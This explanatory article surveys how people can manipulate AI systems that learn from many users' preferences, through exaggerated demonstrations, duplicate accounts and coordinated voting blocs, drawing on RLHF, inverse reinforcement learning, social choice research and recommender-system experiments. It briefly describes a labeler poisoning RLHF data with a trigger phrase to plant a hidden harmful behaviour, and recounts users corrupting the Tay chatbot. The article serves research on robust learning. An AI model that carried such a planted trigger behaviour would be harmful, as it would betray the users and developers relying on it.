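# How people can manipulate an AI system that learns preferences from many users: exaggerated behaviour, duplicate accounts and coordinated blocs

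## What is a shared preference learner, and who has reason to mislead it?

A shared preference learner is an AI system that uses several people's behaviour or feedback to infer what they want, then acts on one combined objective. Its principals are the people whose preferences it should serve. Examples include a film service that tunes a single ranking to the clicks of all its subscribers and a chatbot that a company trains on the ratings of thousands of users. Designers usually assume that people's behaviour and ratings reflect their real preferences. Someone who knows that a system is learning, and roughly how, can break that assumption on purpose. Research on the problem draws on social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, and on mechanism design, the part of economics that looks for rules that produce a good result even when people act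 in their own interest.

### Learning from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a formula that scores situations and actions, and searches for the behaviour that earns the highest total score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a person's observed behaviour, called a demonstration, and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

Inferring preferences from behaviour requires an assumption about how the two are related. The standard assumption is that the person acts optimally or nearly so (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Even then, many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. A person who walks around a lawn may dislike wet grass or may be obeying a sign. Some algorithms allow for mistakes by treating the person as noisily optimal, meaning that the probability of each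 course of action is proportional to $e^{\text{value}}$. Under this model, people mostly choose what is good for them and seldom make serious errors.

### Learning from comparisons

Language models learn from people mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps. First, labelers, who may be paid workers or ordinary users, judge the model's outputs, typically by picking the better of two. Developers then fit a reward model, which predicts those judgments by giving each output a score. Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that score well.

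The second step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which is the noisily optimal assumption applied to a choice between two options. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two answers, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

Equal scores give a 50% probability that a labeler chooses answer A. If A's score is 1 higher, the probability is about 73%, and if it is 3 higher, about 95%. Fitting infers the scores from the choices, so if labelers choose A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the reward model learns to score A about 1 higher.

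A single label therefore shows only which answer somebody picked. The learner estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose, which lets labelers exaggerate. According to the formula, a labeler who mildly prefers A would sometimes pick B. If that labeler picks A every time, the data look like those of someone with a strong preference.

### From many people to one objective

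One way to serve several people is to estimate each person's preferences separately, then combine the estimates. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) describes doing this by running inverse reinforcement learning on each person's demonstrations, feeding the resulting reward functions into a social welfare function, and finding the behaviour that maximises it. The ethical choice is which welfare function to use. A utilitarian one adds up everyone's reward, while an egalitarian one depends only on the reward of the person who gets least.

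The utilitarian version is simple when each person's utility is a weighted sum of the same features, such as how brief and how cautious an answer is. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that the joint objective is then a weighted average of the individual preference weights. Larger numbers affect an average more, so people who report stronger preferences have more influence on the joint objective.

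In standard RLHF, developers pool everyone's labels and fit one reward model to them instead of making separate estimates. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how this treats disagreement as noise around a shared truth. When people really do disagree, the procedure amounts to a voting rule that nobody chose. With unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to assign any score to any answer, it ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. Real training has limited data and flexibility, so its ranking only approximates this one.

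Pooling also discards information. Halpern and colleagues note that if each person supplies one comparison, a population indifferent between two answers produces the same even split as one evenly divided between people who strongly prefer one or the other. The last training step can also magnify any error in its input, because under strong optimisation a small difference in reward shifts a large share of the model's output.

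### Why more principals change the game

An assistant's only user has little reason to deceive it. The standard model is the assistance game, which *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines as a human and an assistant interacting to optimise a shared reward function that only the human knows. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also assumes that the assistant does not know this function. *AssistanceZero* scales the game to an environment with about $10^{400}$ possible reward parameters, but still with a single human.

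The human in this game may well behave oddly, but only to teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person makes two items by hand, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. A person acting for immediate gain makes two paperclips. A robot that began with no idea of the person's taste learns only that paperclips are worth more than staples, and its best guess for a paperclip's value is 0.75. It makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to the person. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot concludes that the two are about equally good and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. This demonstration slightly misstates the person's taste, but both the person and the robot gain by it because they have the same payoff.

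Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of several humans with competing objectives to future work, and remarked that it would resemble mechanism design. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up to the paper of the same title, studies that case. The machine maximises the group's welfare while each human maximises their own, so the game is "no longer fully cooperative" and a human can gain by teaching the machine something false.

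A system might set the brightness of a shared room, on a scale from 0 to 10, to the average of what people report. Three people want 2, 3 and 7. If all are honest, the result is 4. If the third person reports 10 instead, the result is 5, which is closer to the 7 that person wants.

The third person's gain leaves the other two worse off. Suppose each person's loss is the square of the distance between the result and their ideal. Honest reports give losses of 4, 1 and 9, a total of 14, which is the lowest possible. After the exaggeration the losses are 9, 4 and 4, a total of 17. The other two can retaliate by both reporting 0. The average then falls to about 3.3, and the third person ends up worse off than if everyone had told the truth.

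The same room can illustrate three methods of moving the result that recur in the literature. Exaggeration means reporting a stronger preference than one has, as in the earlier report of 10. Duplicate accounts let one person count several times. If the third person opens a second account and truthfully reports 7 from both, the average rises to 4.75. A bloc is a set of distinct people who coordinate. If the first two people agree to report 0 and the third honestly reports 7, the average falls to about 2.3, which is closer to the ideal of each bloc member.

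In a plain average over $n$ people, changing one report by $d$ moves the result by $d/n$. The third person's extra 3 points shift the average by a whole point in a group of three, but by only 0.003 in a group of a thousand. In a large population, a single exaggerator may find the effort pointless, which makes duplicate accounts and coordinated blocs more tempting. The incentive to mislead also depends on how much a person cares about the outcome. A paid labeler who never uses the finished product has little to gain by steering it, whereas a user who rates answers on a service they rely on every day has more reason to. Casper and colleagues expect cost pressure to push companies towards freely collected user data, which would bring in more people of the second sort. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) goes further and treats labelers in general as strategic agents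 once they understand how the system combines their feedback. That claim is about incentives, and how many people act on them is an empirical question.

### Who might have sent the 10?

Suppose the operator of the room sees reports of 2, 3 and 10. The 10 may come from someone who wants 10, from the principal who wants 7 and exaggerates, from an outsider who hopes to make the room unpleasant, or from an honest person who wanted 1 and typed an extra 0.

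The right response depends on who sent the 10 and why. If an outsider sent it, the operator should delete it, and the average of the remaining reports, 2.5, is correct. If the sender was the principal who wants 7, deletion is unjust, because that person has a legitimate claim to have a 7 counted and 2.5 is further from their wish than the honest result of 4. A principal who overstates may also stop if a better rule gives them a better result for reporting honestly, but an outsider bent on damage has no true preference about the room to report. If the 10 was a typing error, the operator could ask again.

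Labelers in RLHF can also have reasons to mislead the system. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study strategic labelers, who choose their labels to make the final model suit their own preferences. They distinguish this from work on adversarial corruption, which assumes that an attacker has altered some fraction of the data. Casper and colleagues describe a malicious labeler who chooses the harmful answer whenever a trigger phrase appears, in order to plant a hidden behaviour in the model.

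Even honest labelers can be unreliable. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and people failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Casper and colleagues add that paying labelers per comparison gives them a reason to hurry.

The learner cannot tell these people apart by their labels. In the model of Kleine Buening and colleagues, an honest labeler's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with that person's true preference weights, and a strategic labeler's choices follow the same formula with different weights. An honest person with those other tastes would have produced the same dataset, so no statistical test on the labels alone can expose the strategic labeler. A malicious labeler can hide in the same way by imitating some plausible taste. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem, since many reward functions fit any given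 demonstration.

Independent mistakes tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, whereas strategic labels keep pushing in the same direction. Independent mistakes also show up as inconsistency in a long record from one person. But honest mistakes can be correlated too, so these differences don't always hold. Casper and colleagues mention that labelers who check answers against a set of constraints may all come to favour evasive ones.

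Sometimes people disagree about who counts as a principal. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from the tweets people sent it, and within 24 hours a group of pranksters had trained it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues attribute the pranksters' success to how extreme their inputs were and how many they sent. They describe the pranksters as users who wanted offensive entertainment, in conflict with other users and with Microsoft, though it would also be natural to call them attackers. Which description is right depends on whose wishes Tay should have served, and no record of the tweets could settle that.

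For people who do count, the obvious remedy is a rule that leaves them nothing to gain by lying. A rule is strategyproof if no single person can get a result they truly prefer by misreporting, whatever the others do. Averaging is not strategyproof, since the third person in the example can move the average closer to 7 by reporting 10. Taking the middle report prevents this, because the middle of 2, 3 and 7 is 3 and stays 3 if the third person reports 10. Strategyproof rules are much harder to find for learners that must choose among many possible behaviours, and Gibbard's theorem, a classic result on voting, rules out most of the attractive candidates. The definition also covers only one person misreporting through one identity, so a strategyproof rule can still be manipulated with duplicate accounts. In the example, two extra reports of 7 change the middle value from 3 to 7.

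## How does exaggerated behaviour change what the learner infers?

In the shared-room example, people exaggerated by reporting a bigger number. With a learner that infers preferences from behaviour, they have to act as if their preferences were stronger than they are. Fickinger and colleagues worked out how to do this against a common family of learning algorithms, and the method is not much harder than the arithmetic in the room example.

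### The learner matches an average

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a park for several people. It watches each of them walk across once, then plans its own routes. It describes a path $\tau$ by its feature counts $\phi(\tau)$, totals such as the metres of grass crossed or the minutes spent in shade. It assumes that a path is worth a weighted sum of these counts, $\omega \cdot \phi(\tau)$, and that people are noisily optimal, so the probability of each path is proportional to $e^{\omega \cdot \phi(\tau)}$. The robot learns by finding the weights $\omega$ that best explain the observed paths, a method called maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

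If the robot pools $N$ demonstrations and fits one set of weights to all of them, the logarithm of their joint probability is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \omega \cdot \phi(\tau_i) - N \log Z(\omega), \qquad Z(\omega) = \sum_{\tau} e^{\omega \cdot \phi(\tau)},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. At the best weights the derivative of this expression is zero. The derivative of $\log Z$ is the feature count that a noisily optimal walker with weights $\omega$ would produce on average, so

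$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega}[\phi] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(\tau_i).$$

The fitted walker therefore has the same average feature count as the demonstrations. Two sets of demonstrations with the same average lead to the same weights, no matter how much the individual paths differ.

A strategic person can work backwards from this. Let $\mu_i$ be the feature count that person $i$ wants the robot to have. If the others' demonstrations stay fixed, the pooled average equals $\mu_i$ when

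$$\phi(\tau_i) = N\mu_i - \sum_{j \neq i}\phi(\tau_j).$$

Person $i$ aims to show $N$ times their ideal, minus the sum of what everyone else shows. This overshoots an honest demonstration by $N$ times the gap between person $i$'s ideal and the honest average. Someone whose ideal already matches the average has no reason to exaggerate.

### Two people and a lawn

Suppose the only feature is the share of the route that runs over grass, from 0 to 1. Person 1 wants 0.2 and person 2 wants 0.6. If both walk as they like, the average is 0.4. Person 2's strategic target is $2 \times 0.6 - 0.2 = 1.0$, so person 2 walks on grass the whole way, which raises the average to exactly 0.6.

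Person 1 can respond by exaggerating too. The target is now $2 \times 0.2 - 1.0 = -0.6$, which no path can achieve, so person 1 avoids grass altogether, the closest available option. Person 2 would then like to show 1.2, which is also impossible, and stays at 1.0. Neither can improve further, and the result is 0.5.

| | Person 1 shows | Person 2 shows | Average | Inferred weight on grass | Total squared loss |
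|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −1.2 | 0.08 |
| Only person 2 exaggerates | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | +1.2 | 0.16 |
| Both exaggerate | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 |

The inferred weights assume that routes with every share of grass are equally available, so a weight of $\omega$ produces an average grass share of $1/(1-e^{-\omega}) - 1/\omega$. Person 2's exaggeration changes the weight from negative to positive, so the robot infers that people mildly like grass rather than mildly dislike it. When both people exaggerate, the weight is zero and the robot infers that nobody cares about grass. Any two strategic people with one ideal below 0.5 and the other above it would produce the same two paths, so the robot cannot recover either person's real preference, even though 0.5 happens to be a tolerable compromise.

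So far the robot behaves like the fitted walker. A robot that strictly maximised the fitted reward would respond more sharply, choosing 0 for any negative weight and 1 for any positive weight. Person 2 would then get a route with no grass by being honest, but an all-grass route by showing anything above 0.8, which is closer to 0.6 than no grass is.

Estimating each person's weights separately doesn't help here. Person 1's walk alone implies a weight of about −4.8, and person 2's honest walk implies about 1.2. If the robot averages the two weights, person 2 can reach 0.6 by showing about 0.86, instead of the 1.0 that pooling required. Less exaggeration is enough because inferred weights grow very quickly as behaviour approaches an extreme.

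In larger groups, a person who exaggerates reaches the limit of the scale sooner. If nine people show 0.2 and a tenth wants the average to be 0.6, the tenth would have to show $10 \times 0.6 - 9 \times 0.2 = 4.2$. The most they can show is 1.0, which raises the average to 0.28, compared with 0.24 if they showed their true preference of 0.6.

The combined effect can still be large if everyone exaggerates. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, analysed a vote in which each person names a number between 0 and 1 and the result is the average. This is the one-feature problem without the walking. They found that strategic voting has only one possible result, with everyone whose ideal is above it voting 1 and everyone whose ideal is below it voting 0. With many people of equal weight, the result is the number $y$ at which the share of people with ideals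 above $y$ equals $y$. How far above $y$ a person's ideal lies no longer matters, although Renault and Trannoy argued for averaging because it takes account of how far apart people's opinions are.

The paper also bounds the damage in large populations. If the true average is 0.5, the strategic result lies between about 0.29 and 0.71, at most 0.21 from the true average. The paper gives 0.21 as the largest possible gap, but its bounds allow 0.25 when the true average is 0.25. For example, if half the people want 0 and half want 0.5, those who want 0.5 all vote 1 and the result is 0.5. People with moderate tastes have the most room to exaggerate, while people who already want 0 can't vote any lower.

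### Finding a misleading path

With one feature, person 2 can work out the lie in their head. Real behaviour takes many steps and changes several features at once, so a strategic person has to find a path with the right total for each feature. On a grid with four possible moves at each step, there are about $10^{24}$ sequences of 40 moves, too many to check one by one.

Fickinger and colleagues avoid this search by using an occupancy measure, a table whose entry $\rho^t_{s,a}$ is the probability of being in place $s$ and taking action $a$ at time $t$. For 30 places, four actions and 40 steps, the table has only 4,800 entries. Every expected feature count is a weighted sum of those entries, so the manipulation becomes a least-squares problem:

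$$\min_{\rho}\left\lVert \sum_{s,a,t}\rho^t_{s,a}\,\phi(s) - \Big(N\mu_i - \sum_{j\neq i}\phi(\tau_j)\Big)\right\rVert^2.$$

The table must also describe physically possible movement. Its entries for the start must match the actual starting position, and the probability of being in a place at one moment must equal the probability of having moved there from somewhere a moment before. These constraints are linear and the squared distance is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. Standard methods solve such problems in polynomial time, meaning the work grows as a fixed power of the table's size. The solver can then read off the path from the table in linear time.

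The speed matters because some voting theorists have hoped that a rule open to manipulation in principle could be safe in practice if a beneficial lie were too hard to compute. Fickinger and colleagues' result rules out that protection for this family of learners, at least against someone who knows what the others have shown.

The method relies on approximations. The best table may describe a random mixture of paths, but a person who gives only one demonstration must choose a single path, and its totals may miss the target. The squared distance also counts errors in all features equally, even those the person doesn't care about. A better measure would be the reward the person loses because the robot has learned the wrong weights, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who used the same kind of distance, point out that calculating this takes a lot of computation. In the earlier of their two papers,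 Fickinger and colleagues call their solver heuristic and its answers approximate.

### The gridworld experiment

That earlier paper tests the solver on a 5-by-6 grid with three features and a horizon of 40 steps. Two simulated people each give one demonstration, the learner fits a single reward to both, and the robot maximises that reward. Person 2's true weights on the three features are (0.9, 1, 0). The solver searches for the best path for person 2, given both the reward from walking it and its effect on the robot.

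When person 1's weights were (1, 0, 0), the honest path was person 2's best response. When they were (0, 0, 1), the solver found a different path that served person 2 better, probably because the two people's preferences conflicted more. Person 2 values the first feature at 0.9, so if person 1 cares only about that feature, the compromise is nearly as good for person 2 as their own favourite. If person 1 cares only about the third feature, they pull the robot towards something worthless to person 2, who then gains by exaggerating their taste for the other features.

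This pattern fits the formula from the lawn example, where a person's incentive to exaggerate depends on how far their ideal is from the average. It also means that disagreement alone doesn't make people lie. Honesty was still person 2's best choice even though the weights (1, 0, 0) and (0.9, 1, 0) are clearly different.

In the follow-up paper, Fickinger and colleagues plotted the return each person got from the robot's path, along with social welfare, while varying how much person 2 cared about the rewards of the demonstration itself. Person 1 was honest throughout. Once person 2 put over 100 times as much weight on the demonstration as on the robot's later behaviour, person 2 had an incentive to be honest and social welfare rose significantly. If the exaggeration had been serving person 2 as intended, person 1 must have gained more from honesty than person 2 lost. The figure of 100 depends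 on the rewards in that grid and is not a general threshold.

Both papers simulate people and use a solver to find each person's best lie, so they don't show whether real people could find that lie or would bother to. Renault and Trannoy mention an early laboratory experiment on average voting, by Marchese and Montefiori, in which participants misreported only mildly and the result fell between the predictions for honest and strategic voting.

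Person 2 also knows person 1's demonstration, but people can exaggerate effectively with less information. Because the solver minimises a squared distance, someone who is unsure what the others will show can use the expected sum of their demonstrations in place of the actual sum. The resulting target is still the best one as long as it is within reach. In a large group, it is usually enough to know on which side of one's ideal the result will fall. Renault and Trannoy cite their earlier work, which shows that in large populations the strategic result is the same whether or not people know one another's preferences.

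The assumption of linearity is a more serious limit. The target formula works because the reward is a weighted sum of a fixed list of features. If the learner fits a neural network that learns its own features, a person can't find the target with one subtraction. They may still gain by misleading the learner, but the proof that a best response is easy to compute no longer applies.

### Exaggerating in order to be understood

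People also exaggerate for a learner's benefit. The person in the paperclip example made one item of each kind although paperclips were worth slightly more to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that someone acting for immediate gain makes one of each only if the two are worth exactly the same. When the person and the learner follow the best joint solution, the person makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

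For longer tasks they propose a rule that trades off the reward of a path against how well it represents the person's tastes:

$$\max_{\tau}\; \phi(\tau)\cdot\theta - \eta\,\lVert \phi_{\theta} - \phi(\tau)\rVert^2.$$

Here $\theta$ is the person's true weights, $\phi_\theta$ is the feature counts those weights would produce on average, and $\eta$ is the importance of teaching. This is the strategic target with $N = 1$. There are no other demonstrations to cancel out, so $N\mu_i - \sum_{j \neq i}\phi(\tau_j)$ reduces to $\mu_i$, the person's true ideal. A group member can mislead the learner using the same calculation that a lone teacher uses to be clear.

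Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the teaching rule with 500 randomly drawn sets of reward weights, in versions of a navigation task with 3 and 10 features. Robots that learned from people following the rule lost less reward than robots that learned from people who simply did the task well. In the paper's illustration, a simulated person who maximised reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. A simulated person who followed the rule visited both good areas.

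Real people teach in a similar way. In *Showing versus Doing* (2026, first presented in 2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues ran two online experiments with 60 recruits each. In one, people moved to one of three goals on a grid, either to earn their own bonus or to show a partner where the reward was. For two of the goals, those showing a partner took the less ambiguous route more often, in an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those just doing the task.

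The other experiment comes closer to preference learning. Participants crossed a grid with three colours of tile, and each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points. People who knew that a learner would watch them made detours over safe colours and walked back and forth across them. They returned to a tile they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people who were only doing the task. The detours didn't significantly change the points they earned. Ho and colleagues then fed the paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. It recovered the true rewards better from the people who knew they would be watched, although it treated their paths as if they were only doing the task.

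### Could the learner tell the two apart?

When person 2 walks across the park entirely on grass, the same path has at least three possible explanations. Person 2 may love grass, may be showing the robot that the grass is safe to cross, or may be trying to cancel out person 1's influence on the robot.

Even the easier task of separating teachers from people who simply act is error-prone. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, reanalysed the tile data of Ho and colleagues using one mathematical model of a person doing the task and another of a person teaching it. The doing model was the better fit for 89.7% of participants in the doing group, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. Milli and Dragan also knew which tiles were safe, whereas a learner has to work out both the rewards and the person's intentions from the same behaviour.

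Their advice for a robot in doubt is to take people literally. They prove that if the person and the robot share one payoff, the four possible pairings always rank in this order from best to worst, though some may tie:

1. a person who teaches, with a robot that expects teaching
2. a person who teaches, with a robot that reads behaviour literally
3. a person who just acts, with a robot that reads behaviour literally
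4. a person who just acts, with a robot that expects teaching

The first and last steps down this list hold because each robot is the best response to the kind of person it is designed for. The middle step holds because the teacher has adapted to the literal robot, and whatever helps the teacher also helps the robot. A robot that interprets a teacher literally therefore never does worse than one that interprets ordinary behaviour as teaching. With the real participants, the literal robot did slightly better even when people were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant.

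The middle step fails when principals have conflicting preferences. In the park, person 2 also adapts to a robot that takes behaviour literally. Person 2 does better as a result, but the total squared loss doubles from 0.08 to 0.16. The proof covers only games in which everyone has the same payoff, so it doesn't support taking behaviour literally as the safe default in a shared system.

A more promising sign is how a person's behaviour changes depending on who else is in the group. Person 2 would show 0.6 if alone, 1.0 alongside somebody who shows 0.2, and 0.4 alongside somebody who shows 0.8. If they walked as they liked, they would show 0.6 every time, so a robot that had watched them in several groups could detect this pattern. But helpful people also adapt to others, for instance by demonstrating something that nobody has shown yet. A strategic person who expects the comparison can also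 show the same exaggerated behaviour everywhere, including when alone.

A robot that knew person 2 was playing the best response could partly undo the exaggeration. Person 2 showed 1.0 and person 1 showed 0.2, and the average is 0.6, which is person 2's real ideal. But 1.0 is the most grass anyone can show, so person 2 would have taken the same walk with an ideal of 0.7 or 0.9, and the robot learns only that the ideal is at least 0.6. If both people are strategic and show 0 and 1, it learns only that one ideal is at most 0.5 and the other is at least 0.5. Correcting for exaggeration also gives anyone who expects the correction a new best response.

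Little later work seems to address strategic demonstrators whose preferences conflict. Research on assistance has continued to focus on a single human. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, for example, notes that the human's best action depends on what the robot currently believes, and assumes that both know the robot's initial belief. In a shared system, the robot's belief also depends on what other people have shown it, which each person may have to guess. In 2025, Kleine Buening and colleagues studied strategic behaviour among several people, but their labelers compare outputs instead of demonstrating a task.

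## Do real users change their behaviour to steer a learner?

Fickinger and colleagues used a solver to find the best lie for their simulated people. To steer a learner, real people have to notice that it is learning from them, guess which of their actions affect what it learns, and care enough about the result to act differently. Most of the evidence that they do this comes from recommender systems, which choose songs, videos or products for each user based on what that user did before.

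### Naive and strategic users

Designers of recommender systems commonly assume that a listener's reaction to a song depends only on the song. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, argue that this assumption rarely holds, because users can act strategically. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, based an experiment on a simplified version of their model.

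In the model, a service recommends an item $Z_t$ at each of $T$ steps. The user responds with some behaviour $B_t$, such as listening for 50 seconds and clicking "like", and receives a payoff $U(Z_t, B_t)$. A naive user chooses whatever is best at that moment:

$$\pi^{\text{naive}}(Z_t) = \arg\max_{B}\, U(Z_t, B).$$

A strategic user chooses a policy $\pi$, a rule for responding to every item, that gives the highest expected total:

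$$\pi^{\text{strat}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\mathcal{A}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(Z_t, B_t)\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the algorithm the user believes the service runs, and the belief may be wrong. Someone who would enjoy a cat video may skip it because they expect one click to fill their feed with cats. If they think the service tracks only likes, they can watch the video without pressing the like button.

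Strategic and naive users behave identically when $T = 1$. Otherwise, a strategic user's behaviour changes with their beliefs about the algorithm and with the prospect of future recommendations, while a naive user's depends on neither. An experimenter can test for both differences without knowing what anyone truly likes.

### The music player

Cen and colleagues recruited 750 people online and kept 657 after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or had extreme scores. Each person used a custom music player for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose songs at random from a bank of 196, regardless of what the listener did, so better recommendations for one group could not explain differences between groups.

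In the first manipulation, the researchers told half the participants that they were testing a music discovery algorithm and that participants would judge its personal recommendations at the end. They told the other half that they wanted to learn what music the general population likes.

The second manipulation varied what participants were told about the algorithm. In a warm-up session, all of them were asked to behave as they would on a service like Spotify. Before the next session, one group received the same instructions again. A second group was told that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and a third that it would give more weight to dwell time, the time they spent on each song.

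| Outcome in the second session | Expecting recommendations, compared with not | Hearing that likes count, compared with no information | Hearing that dwell time counts, compared with no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs liked or disliked | +3.6 | +2.9 | −3.0 |
| Skips within five seconds | +3.0 | not significant | not significant |
| Other clicks on the player | +6.9 | not significant | not significant |
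| Average dwell time (log scale) | −0.2 | not significant | not significant |
| Spread of dwell times (log scale) | −0.3 | −0.2 (p = .06) | +0.2 (p = .06) |

The clearest effect was on likes and dislikes. People told that these counted used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people told that dwell time counted. That is about 1.8 times as many, though the paper's abstract gives 1.9. Someone trying to steer the system through dwell time should stay longer on favourites and leave other songs sooner, which would increase the spread of their dwell times without necessarily changing the average. The spread was larger among people told that dwell time counted, but the evidence for this difference is weak.

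People who expected recommendations clicked more and moved through the songs faster. Cen and colleagues think these participants gave up some listening pleasure to provide more feedback. The promise of recommendations added 4.7 likes and dislikes for frequent users of music services and 1.5 for infrequent users, presumably because frequent users had more to gain from good recommendations.

One result fits the model less well. Information about the algorithm should have had less effect on people who expected no recommendations, since they had nothing to gain by adapting to it, but Cen and colleagues found no significant difference. Participants may have brought habits from real platforms, but some may have used the button because the instructions had just mentioned it.

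This second possibility is an example of experimenter demand, where participants do what they think the researchers want. Cen and colleagues offer three arguments that it cannot explain their results. The best is that promising recommendations changed every outcome, even though each participant saw only one version of the study description and neither version said which actions the algorithm used. The promise may also have made people more attentive in general, but that would not be experimenter demand.

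Their next argument is that people changed behaviour that the instructions hadn't mentioned. The drop in likes among people who heard about dwell time is convincing evidence of this, but the effect of information about likes on dwell time has a p-value of .06, so it is weak evidence. Their last argument is that younger and older people responded differently. Participants under 35 made 5.6 more fast skips when they expected recommendations, and older ones made 1.3 more. However, the researchers had planned to divide the groups at 25 and changed the cutoff because only 72 participants were younger than that.

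Even if demand effects explain none of the results, people can steer a learner without misreporting their tastes. A person who marks 12 songs as liked instead of 6 may enjoy all 12. The experiment measured how much feedback people gave but had no independent record of their tastes, so it can't show how much of the feedback was false.

A designer can still misread honest feedback of this kind. Cen and colleagues describe a service that tries out a new algorithm and gets more clicks. Users may like the new suggestions less and be clicking more to correct them, but the designer could easily conclude that they prefer the new algorithm.

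### What people say they do

After the sessions, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them on real platforms. The question included an example of each, which may have encouraged people to say yes. The researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classified 47% of answers as showing clear strategic behaviour, 28% as showing none, and the rest as unclear. The 47% is a rough estimate, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

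Some respondents did describe misreporting their preferences. One avoided giving a thumbs-up to songs they liked because they didn't want a feed full of similar artists. Another gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear more punk, explaining that "sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". A YouTube user clicked "like" on videos they disliked and "dislike" on ones they enjoyed so that the service could not pigeonhole them.

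Several people kept more than one account. One had many YouTube accounts so that links from friends would not affect their recommendations. These people used duplicate accounts to keep their tastes separate, not to gain extra influence, but a shared preference learner that pooled all the accounts would still give them extra weight.

Self-reports may also miss some strategic behaviour. In the experiment, even participants who said they had not changed how they interacted gave more likes and dislikes after hearing that these counted.

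Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, surveyed 100 American TikTok users recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Nearly 60% said they did something to influence their future feed. About 30% said they would watch a wider range of content in a private mode that did not record their behaviour. Some of them wanted to avoid embarrassment, but nine mentioned videos that would otherwise clog their feed. The respondents were older than typical TikTok users, and the sample is too small to draw strong conclusions about the platform as a whole.

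The survey also asked people which video they would watch to make TikTok show them more sport. Most chose a beard-cutting video in one scenario and a weight-loss video in another. When explaining their choices across all the scenarios, more than half relied on ideas about what men and women traditionally watch. People who steer this way are imitating a stereotype of the audience they want the service to place them in.

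### When exaggeration affects a whole group

Haupt and colleagues modelled what happens when many users change their behaviour to steer recommendations. In their model, a service first shows new users a mix of videos and counts what they watch, then recommends one type to each user. The service is designed to give every user recommendations they enjoy, but it assumes that their early viewing reflects their real preferences, while users choose what to watch with later recommendations in mind.

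Their main example has a majority and a minority group of users. Both groups enjoy 90% of mainstream videos and none of the videos aimed at the other group. Majority users enjoy all the videos aimed at them, while minority users enjoy 90% of theirs. Watching an enjoyable video is worth 1 and watching a disliked one is worth −1. Later recommendations matter twice as much as the early videos.

Haupt and colleagues describe an equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone. In it, majority users choose videos according to their real tastes. Minority users watch every video aimed at them, including the 10% they dislike, and skip the mainstream videos they would enjoy, because watching those would make them look like majority users.

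The example's formula for the minority's share of users gives more than half, which can't be right for a minority. Its recommendation rule also gives minority videos to anyone who has watched no majority or mainstream videos, so a person who skips those has no reason to watch minority videos they dislike. A milder version works with the same payoffs. If the service recommends minority videos only to people who have watched at least one, minority users gain by watching some they dislike, since they might otherwise finish the first phase without watching any. They can still watch the mainstream videos they like. So minorities can have a reason to exaggerate their differences, but they don't always have to give up mainstream content to do it.

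A more general theorem in the paper shows that when there are only two types of user and one type exaggerates, each member of that type would do at least as well if the others in it behaved honestly. The service learns to expect exaggerated behaviour from the group, so it becomes less likely to recognise members whose behaviour is less extreme, which gives each of them more reason to exaggerate.

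As one remedy, Haupt and colleagues suggest promising users that watching mainstream videos will not affect their recommendations. In their example, minority users can then enjoy those videos freely, but the service has less evidence about each person, so its later recommendations may be worse.

### Steering one's own feed and steering a shared result

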